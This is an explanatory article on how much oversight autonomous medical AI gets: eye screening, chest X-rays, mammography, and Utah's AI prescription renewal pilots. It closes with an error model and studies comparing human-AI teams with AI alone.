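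In the worked example, if 64% of the 872 correctly referred patients attend, 558 see a specialist and 314 don't. Missed appointments therefore leave more than twice as many patients without a diagnosis as the AI's misses do. Raising attendance to 80% would get about 140 more patients to a specialist, while a perfect AI would add only about 80.

Whether 558 is a good result depends on how many people would have gone for an eye exam without AI. At 22%, specialists would have seen 220 of the 1,000 people with the disease. At 50%, they would have seen 500, and the AI's advantage would be small.

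*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, although doctors have had a billing code for it since 2021. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract and reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system. Competing systems include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested AEYE-DS in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients. Most of these researchers work for the maker of AEYE-DS.

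### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Oxipit's ChestLink issues the report itself when it finds no abnormality on a chest X-ray and leaves the rest to radiologists. Oxipit received the first European class IIb CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously. The appeal is obvious in Britain, where about 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

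For this task, developers can set a very cautious threshold, because doubtful images go to a radiologist. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities between 28% and 67%. If 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity would wrongly clear 10 of them. It would also correctly clear between 2,520 and 6,030 of the 9,000 normal ones, leaving radiologists with roughly 4,000 to 7,500 X-rays to read. Thousands of these would be normal X-rays that the software had marked as suspicious, which could bias the radiologists and lead to unnecessary tests.

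Developers also disagree about whether harmless long-standing changes count as normal, so products with the same sensitivity can perform differently. A normal X-ray doesn't always mean the patient is well. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan, but software that analyses only the image can't.

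As of April 2026, British rules still required a human to sign every report. A clinic in Singapore gets some of the speed of autonomous reading while a radiologist still reports every X-ray. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes how, since January 2025, the clinic's primary care doctors have been able to act on X-rays that the AI classes as normal without waiting for the radiologist's report the next day. X-rays that the AI classes as abnormal go to the front of the radiologists' queue.

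### Breast screening: one reader or two

Many breast screening programs have two people read every mammogram. AI could replace one of them, or decide which scans need both.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the second idea. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Scans with a 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI's score alone determined how many radiologists read a scan, but at least one always did.

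*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due. They are the best available count of missed cancers, although some weren't yet visible at screening.

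| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the AI met their standard, but the trial didn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The clearest benefit was finding more cancers with less work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from allocating readers and how much from automatic advice.

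Studies of AI as an independent reader have let the AI decide even less. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score could send a scan to a consensus discussion even if both had passed it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. AuntMinnie reports that one radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, but two radiologists had still read every scan used in that comparison. In Britain's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI could only trigger another review by senior readers after human readers had decided not to recall a woman.

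*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's AI on 115,973 British mammograms from 2015 and 2016, with more than three years of follow-up. Reading time fell by 32%, even though disagreements that needed another human review rose by 60%. The human-AI pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the human readers had found. The scans are old, however, and a simulation can't fully show how human arbitrators would treat cases flagged by the AI in practice.

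| Study | What the AI decided alone | Who still read every scan |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | At least one radiologist |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Whether a scan that both radiologists had passed went to discussion | Two radiologists |
| GEMINI | Whether senior readers took another look | Two human readers |
| Google's simulation | Nothing, since the screening was over | Human readers, years earlier |

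None of these studies let the AI clear a woman without a human reading her scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of the different workflows, includes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues in which the AI cleared women on its own, using a threshold chosen to clear about half of all examinations.

### Errors that nobody sees

When Google's AI ran in shadow mode at two London screening services in 2023, it flagged far too many women for recall. At one service it flagged 11.3%, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues had set the threshold using data from about 2016, and the women and equipment had changed since. After about two weeks they reset it, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its rate had also differed by equipment in the older scans, where it flagged 10.9% of women imaged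 with a newer camera model and 6.3% of those imaged with its predecessor.

This drift was easy to notice because it produced too many alarms. If the AI had flagged too few women, the service would have seemed to be running smoothly while the missed cancers grew. The London deployment found 73 cancers in 9,266 women, about 8 per 1,000. At that rate, a service that screens 500 women a week would find about four cancers in a typical week, so a week with two would alarm nobody. Interval cancers would eventually reveal the problem, but counting them in MASAI took two years of follow-up.

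The accuracy of human readers also drifts, but not in the same way for all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each test 200 people with diabetes a year, 10% of whom have retinopathy, and a faulty update lowers the AI's sensitivity from 87.2% to 80%. Each clinic would miss one or two more patients a year, too few for anyone there to notice, but together the clinics would miss 1,440 more.

A change that looks like an improvement can also alter who gets a second reader. A newer version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Makers can test each change before release. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that Digital Diagnostics tested a handheld version of its eye system, which takes one lower-contrast photograph per eye, in a new study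 at eight clinics.

Without human reports to compare, hospitals cannot run the audits that normally reveal such faults. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has cleared. The sample would have to be large, since in the chest X-ray example checking 100 would probably reveal no misses.

Software built to detect one disease can also miss others, even when it is right about its target. In the pivotal trial, the AI didn't flag 6 of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The system wasn't designed to find these conditions, but an ophthalmologist might have noticed them. A patient loses out if she takes "no retinopathy" to mean "healthy eyes" and cancels her eye appointment, but not if she wouldn't have had an exam anyway.

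### Is it worth removing the reader?

Besides access, the main arguments for autonomy are speed and consistency. In London, the AI typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reader took two days. Software also doesn't get tired, and a locked version gives the same answer to the same image. But it also repeats its mistakes, and the German hospital's experience suggests that the image depends a good deal on who takes it.

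The case for autonomous reading is strongest where the alternative is no exam. A diabetic patient who would never have visited an eye clinic is better off with a test that misses 13% of disease than with no test. In breast screening the alternative is two trained readers, so AI that clears scans without a clinician has to meet a much higher standard.

Removing the easy cases may also affect the radiologists who read the rest. Nash and colleagues worry that a list full of difficult X-rays will tire them and weaken their sense of what normal looks like. Trainees would also see fewer normal images. These effects are plausible, especially given the Polish colonoscopy results, but Nash and colleagues present them as concerns rather than measured effects. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' lists, which would give up part of the time saved.

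Patients may object too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. People who have used it seem more comfortable with it. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, 85% of those who had the AI eye exam said they would likely choose one again, although some had taken part in an earlier study of the same system and may have liked it already.

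## AI that drafts or issues prescriptions and care plans

When autonomous eye software wrongly refers a patient, a specialist examines her and corrects the mistake, but a wrong prescription may not get a second check. Unless a pharmacist notices the problem, the patient takes the drug. A clinic that lets AI prepare prescriptions therefore has to decide whether a physician approves each one before release, reviews each one afterward, or reviews only a sample.

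The table assumes that reading one case takes three minutes:

| Form of check | What the reviewer sees | Physician time per 1,000 prescriptions | Errors she can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before release | The AI's notes and draft for every patient | 50 hours | Any error she can spot in the notes, before the first dose |
| Review after release | The same, plus any complaints or pharmacist's questions since | 50 hours | The rest of the course, but not the doses already taken |
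| Review of a 10% sample | The same, for one patient in ten | 5 hours | Errors in the sampled cases, and faults common enough to appear among them |

Reviewing every case after release takes as much physician time as sign-off, but the patient doesn't have to wait. It also catches many errors early enough to correct them. If a physician finds a mistake in a 90-day prescription within a week, she can phone the patient before most of the pills have been taken. But the call would come too late for a patient who has an allergic reaction to the first pill.

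Reviewing a sample of prescriptions protects few individual patients, so its main use is to reveal faults in the system. If the AI makes a dangerous error in 5 of 1,000 prescriptions and physicians read a random 100, there is a 59% chance that they see none of the five errors.

All three checks miss facts that the AI never collected. If the notes list no new symptoms because the chatbot didn't ask about swollen ankles, even a careful physician may approve the prescription.

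### AMIE: the AI takes the history and a physician approves the plan

Google's AMIE is an LLM system that interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested g-AMIE, a version with guardrails that takes patients' histories but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal advice. It writes a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician then reads and edits both and decides whether to send the message.

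The study used 60 scenarios played by patient actors. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a separate group of primary care physicians did g-AMIE's job under the same restrictions. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and its plans were still better than theirs after the supervising physicians had edited them. Supervising g-AMIE took less time than physicians needed for complete text consultations in earlier research.

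The study design favored the AI because clinicians normally explain and advise while taking a history, and those in the study had no training in taking one without doing so. The experiment therefore doesn't show that g-AMIE with a supervisor is better than an ordinary visit. The time saving is also uncertain because it comes from comparing separate studies.

In 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported a feasibility study in which 100 real patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Human supervisors watched the chats and never had to stop one. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the physicians' overall, but found the physicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Every patient then saw a physician, so the study did not test whether a physician's sign-off can replace a visit.

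### Doctronic: prescription renewals by chatbot

Utah is testing whether physicians can stop signing off on some prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for companies that want to try AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. The service started in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and the state announced it in January. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

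The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, describes these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
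3. The software searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she was due to have.
5. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict, or suggest a complication, a physician takes over.
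6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point.

Doctronic may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. The list of permitted drugs originally had nearly 200 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the renewals as treatment for specific chronic conditions, although the list also includes a cough-and-cold combination.

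Under the original agreement, physicians would approve renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the pharmacy received it, and then only a monthly sample of 5–10%. Under these terms, 250 uneventful renewals of cholesterol pills could have ended advance approval for blood thinners too.

The state has since fixed this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now sign off on 250 renewals for each group of drugs before it moves to the next phase, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups match the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, the whole list will need at least 2,250 renewals to advance. The list also no longer includes butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, or flecainide, a heart-rhythm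 drug.

A Doctronic physician remains the named prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI will decide alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). A pharmacist therefore won't be able to tell from the name on a prescription whether a physician has looked at the case.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, while Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gives 97%.

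The two figures probably measure different things, since the 97% counts every case in which at least one of two physicians agreed. If each case had two reviewers and 91% is their average rate of agreement, then both approved about 85% of the recommended renewals, they disagreed with each other on 12%, and both objected to 3%. If each physician had objected to 9% of cases at random, both would have objected to the same case less than 1% of the time. So the 3% probably includes some real mistakes by the AI, and not just differences in how cautious the physicians were.

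Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to escalate and considered the other 31% overcautious. So out of every 100 people who asked for a renewal, about 19 were rightly sent to a physician and another 9 were sent unnecessarily. Those 9 were somewhat inconvenienced, which seems reasonable for a new system.

Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is an encouraging sign of how well the AI judges the facts it has. But the physicians were reviewing the AI's own interviews, so they could all agree and still miss something the chatbot hadn't asked about.

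About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thinks the system's guardrails make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

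Throughout this period, a physician approved every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. The lack of serious incidents is therefore evidence about AI with physician sign-off, and much weaker evidence about AI without it. As of July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

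### Legion and August: more renewals, with different limits

Utah's second prescribing agreement is with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as SSRI antidepressants. A Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summary lists controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics among the drugs it may not renew. The AI must immediately hand the patient to a clinician if there are signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* adds worsening symptoms and mismatches in identity or prescription to these triggers.

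Hard stops are easier to audit than a general instruction to escalate complex cases, but they work only if the AI recognizes the sign that should trigger them. A patient with early mania may feel wonderful and say so to the chatbot. Her own psychiatrist might notice that she is talking faster than usual, but a list of questions could easily miss this.

Legion also has numerical targets for agreement with physicians, while Doctronic's contract lists this as a benchmark without setting a number. Legion must exceed 98% in the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would have missed the first target at either 91% or the more generous 97%. The comparison is rough because the two pilots cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

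August AI, which makes a health companion app, also has an agreement to renew routine prescriptions. Expect Fitness's software will screen women's symptoms and design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither company had begun by October 8, 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Nolla: first prescriptions for acne

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI chooses a new treatment instead of renewing one a clinician chose. Adults with mild to moderate acne pay a $4.99 monthly subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software scores the acne and recommends one of eight treatments. Patients check in weekly, and a clinician takes over for those who aren't improving, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence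 prescribe acne treatments* describes.

All eight treatments, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, are applied to the skin. Nolla's AI may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. It must also block or escalate the case of anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs.

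News reports differ on whether physicians check the AI's prescriptions in Utah. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) says AI prescribes "without direct human oversight," but the article says physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy gets them. ASCO AI in Oncology also reports that a physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. It says prescriptions are then reviewed daily after they are issued, while TechSpot says these later reviews are weekly.

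According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before release in the first stage. So at the launch in October, Nolla's AI only drafted prescriptions for physicians to approve. It can issue them only after physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and it has missed no hard stops. Physicians would then review prescriptions weekly, after release, and later review a monthly sample of at least 10%.

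| Pilot | Sign-off before release | Review after release | Long-term sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients in the original agreement | 5–10% each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | Every case in the first stage, by two physicians | Weekly | At least 10% each month |

After a critical failure or a severe adverse event, Nolla must notify the state within 24 hours and go back to having a physician review every case. Liu and Liu similarly propose moving a system to a lower level of autonomy if its safeguards fail.

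Nolla's target for agreement is lower than Legion's, even though Nolla also has to make the diagnosis. The lower target may be reasonable because Nolla's drugs are milder. TechSpot reports that Nolla's chief executive has said their side effects are limited to skin irritation and dryness. Patients can also stop using a cream. Nolla's reviewing physicians can presumably check the diagnosis against the photographs, whereas a physician who reviews a Doctronic renewal has to rely much more on what the patient typed.

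Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but the pilot has no published results yet. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, also sees promise in using such platforms for urinary tract infections. That would be much harder. For the woman with the fever and the warfarin prescription, the system would have to recognize that her fever rules out the simple treatment and find out about a drug she might not mention.

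### The dispute over renewals

The main argument for AI renewals is that patients run out of medicine they need. Doctronic's proposal cites estimates that failure to take prescribed drugs costs the United States $100–300 billion a year in direct health care expenses. It also notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians. For Legion, the state cites up to 500,000 residents who lack adequate access to mental health care. A chatbot that is available late at night and in several languages could help some of these people.

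However, people miss doses for many reasons, including cost, side effects and forgetting. Faster renewals address only some of these reasons, so the savings from Doctronic would be a small part of that total even if the service worked perfectly.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may have new side effects, be taking a new drug, or no longer be on the best treatment. They also objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the service was live. The state refused the next day because physicians were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the members' objection to later phases.

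The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, expressing concern and urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians had earlier objected that the state was going ahead without the necessary guardrails.

In the board's account, a physician reassesses the patient at each renewal, while Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both probably happen. A chatbot that asks about side effects and interactions may well be more thorough than a clinician who approves thirty requests between appointments. But even the hurried clinician usually has the patient's record, and may notice that she is a year overdue for a blood test.

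Missing records seem to be the strongest objection. Suppose a man takes apixaban, whose correct dose depends partly on kidney function, and his kidneys have weakened since his last visit. He feels well, answers every question honestly and has an up-to-date prescription, so the AI renews it. A physician relying on the same interview would probably renew it too. Only someone who looked up his latest blood test, or ordered a new one, would catch the problem.

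The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and weighed this against how much information clinicians nationwide have when they renew prescriptions. The state's slides later listed improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

Critics are also right that the evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent care visits. Doctronic's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

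### What data would settle it

Whether AI renewal of prescriptions helps patients overall depends largely on what would have happened to them without it. As a made-up example, suppose an AI handles 1,000 renewals, and 200 of these patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine. If 1 in 100 of those 200 would have come to harm, the AI prevents two injuries. The other 800 would have gone to their own doctors, and in 1 out of 200 of these cases the doctor would have caught a problem that the AI misses. That makes four bad renewals, and if a quarter of them cause harm, the AI causes one injury, fewer than the two it prevents.

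If only 50 of the 1,000 would have run out, the AI prevents half an injury and causes about 1.2, so it does more harm than good even though its accuracy is the same. Agreement rates would be the same in both situations. Pharmacy records could help tell them apart, since they show how often patients had gaps between prescriptions before and after they began using the service.

Better still, the state could randomly offer AI renewals to some patients and not others, then compare the two groups' days without medication, blood pressure control and use of emergency care. The state plans to measure public health outcomes, but mostly in later phases, when physicians will be checking less. Having the comparison group in place before sign-off ends would therefore be useful.

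Independent physicians could check for errors that sign-off misses by reassessing a random sample of renewals with each patient's full medical record, without knowing what the AI had recommended. They could do the same for renewals from ordinary clinics, for which nobody in this dispute has provided an error rate.

The monthly reports that Doctronic must file won't answer these questions. They cover complaints, how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with it. Doctronic must also report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in an emergency room after a renewal may never tell the company.

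## Comparing error rates under the three designs

A design's error rate depends on how often the AI would correct a clinician's mistake, how often it would turn a correct decision into a wrong one, and how the clinician uses its advice. A simple model can combine these factors. The values here are made up, so the results don't predict any real clinic's error rate, but they show what makes one design better than another.

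| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the clinician is wrong without AI | 10% |
| s | Chance that the AI is right when she would be wrong | 70% |
| f | Chance that the AI is wrong when she would be right | 5% |
| q1 | Chance that she asks when she would be wrong | 40% |
| q0 | Chance that she asks when she would be right | 35% |
| h | Chance that she adopts right advice when she would be wrong | 60% |
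| b | Chance that she adopts wrong advice when she would be right | 30% |

With on-request consultation, the error rate is:

e(1 − q1·s·h) + (1 − e)·q0·f·b

The first term covers the clinician's own mistakes. The AI corrects one of these only if she asks for advice, the advice is right and she follows it. The second term covers new mistakes, which happen when she would have been right on her own but asks for advice, gets wrong advice and follows it.

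With automatic advice, she gets advice on every case, so q1 and q0 both become 1:

e(1 − s·h) + (1 − e)·f·b

With an autonomous system, the output always takes effect, so h and b become 1 as well:

e(1 − s) + (1 − e)·f

In 10,000 cases, a clinician without AI would make 1,000 errors. The three designs compare like this:

| Design | Her own errors that remain | New errors | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
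| On-request consultation | 832 | 47 | 879 | 8.8% |
| Automatic advice | 580 | 135 | 715 | 7.2% |
| Autonomous system | 300 | 450 | 750 | 7.5% |

On-request consultation has the highest error rate because the clinician doesn't consult the AI in 600 of the 1,000 cases she would get wrong on her own. If she consulted it in all of those 1,000 cases and only those, this design would have the lowest error rate, at 5.8%. But doctors' doubts predict their mistakes poorly, so in the model she consults the AI almost as often when she is right as when she is wrong.

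Automatic advice loses its advantage if clinicians stop paying attention to it. If alert fatigue lowers h to 20% and b to 10%, the error rate with automatic advice rises to about 9.1%, which is higher than with on-request consultation, even though the AI's accuracy is unchanged.

### When removing the clinician reduces errors

Comparing the last two formulas shows that an autonomous system makes fewer errors than automatic advice when

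e·s·(1 − h) > (1 − e)·f·(1 − b)

The left side is how often the clinician would reject correct advice that she needed, and the right side is how often she would stop wrong advice from doing harm. In the example, she rejects correct advice in 280 cases and stops wrong advice in 315, so her review prevents a net 35 errors.

That balance changes quickly as the AI improves. If f falls to 2%, she still rejects right advice in 280 cases but stops wrong advice in only 126. With the other values unchanged, autonomy wins once f is below about 4.4%:

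| f | On request | Automatic advice | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 2% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 4.8% |

The result also depends on whether clinicians can tell right advice from wrong. If they accept both equally often, h equals b, and the error rate with automatic advice lies between the clinician's and the AI's. A clinician with AI can make fewer errors than either would alone only if she rejects wrong advice more often than right advice.

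In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 35.4%. With those rates in the model, automatic advice has an error rate of 7.1%, almost the same as with the made-up values.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose a plan that the AI had mentioned in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase didn't differ significantly between good and poor advice.

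### What the model leaves out

The model counts all errors equally, but a missed heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. When f is 2%, autonomy's advantage disappears if the errors the AI introduces are more than about 2.2 times as harmful as those it fails to correct. The model also ignores delay, though an answer in five minutes may be worth more than a slightly more accurate one next week.

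The example assumes a fixed number of errors that the clinician and the AI share. The AI is also wrong in 300 of the 1,000 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and none of the designs corrects those errors. In practice, the AI's agreement could make these errors worse, because a doctor may be slower to reconsider a wrong diagnosis that the AI has confirmed.

The model also holds f constant, although one faulty update could raise it in every clinic on the same day. If f rose from 2% to 10%, errors would go from 480 to 1,200 per 10,000 cases with an autonomous system, but only from 634 to 850 with automatic advice. So clinicians whose reviews slightly increase errors in normal times could still be a useful safeguard against such faults. On these numbers, though, the fault would have to be present about 31% of the time before their reviews reduced errors overall, so finding faults quickly is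 probably a better remedy.

Finally, e can change, because clinicians may lose skill when the AI does the work or learn from its alerts. Either effect could eventually matter more than the difference between 7.2% and 7.5%.

### AI alone against physicians

Recent studies suggest that AI is now often better than physicians at diagnosing from written records. The best-known is Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. They took 76 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital and compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists of possible diagnoses and could hardly ever tell which ones came from AI. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

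| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. In a separate test with five written cases about how to manage a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%. Physicians in an earlier study had scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% with their usual resources. However, the AI had no significant advantage at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. These results first appeared in December 2024 in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and models have improved a lot since.

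Accuracy alone doesn't show whether removing the physician would help, because that depends on s and f. At triage, o1 was right in 51 of the 76 cases and wrong in 25, while the first physician was wrong in 34. If all 25 of the AI's errors were among those 34, the physician could not have corrected any of them. If none were, a perfect combination of the two would have solved all 76 cases. Both accuracy rates are the same either way, so studies like this one should also report how often each was right when the other was wrong.

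Both sides also worked only from text, without what a physician would learn by seeing and examining the patient. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often about what to do next and where to send the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis.

The AI's lead in diagnosis may not extend to practical plans. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which LLMs tended to recommend more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, at a higher projected cost. An autonomous system would order all of these tests and referrals. In the paper's own study, however, the nine primary care physicians often picked only some of the AI's suggestions and added few inappropriate ones.

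### Do human-AI teams beat the better of the two?

In the largest collection of experiments on people working with generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers in medicine and many other fields. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the team did on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

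The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, when most of the AI systems were older types. Teams did 0.64 better than humans alone but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the 0.23 average combined two opposite results. Teams did 0.46 better than the human alone where the human was better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

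The error model shows the same pattern. When f is 10%, the clinician makes fewer errors (10%) than the AI (12%), and automatic advice does better than either, at 8.5%. When f is 2%, the AI makes fewer errors than the clinician, and involving the clinician raises the error rate from 4.8% to 6.3%. As the AI improves, clinicians have fewer of its mistakes to catch but still reject some of its good advice, so involving them can increase errors even if they are as careful as before.

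The averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic, because results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also did most of the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. For medicine, *AI Consilium* cites two meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the gain varied, and the risk of bias was substantial.

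An experiment with radiologists helps explain why teams fall short. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average. Confident estimates improved accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved their accuracy.

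The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they also treated it as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with a 20% probability of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by four. Her estimate is now 50%. If the AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 50%, she has learned nothing new. But if she counts the shadow again, she multiplies the odds by another four and arrives at 80%.

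Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that teams did better when the human and the AI divided the work, though their comparison can't show that the division caused the better results.

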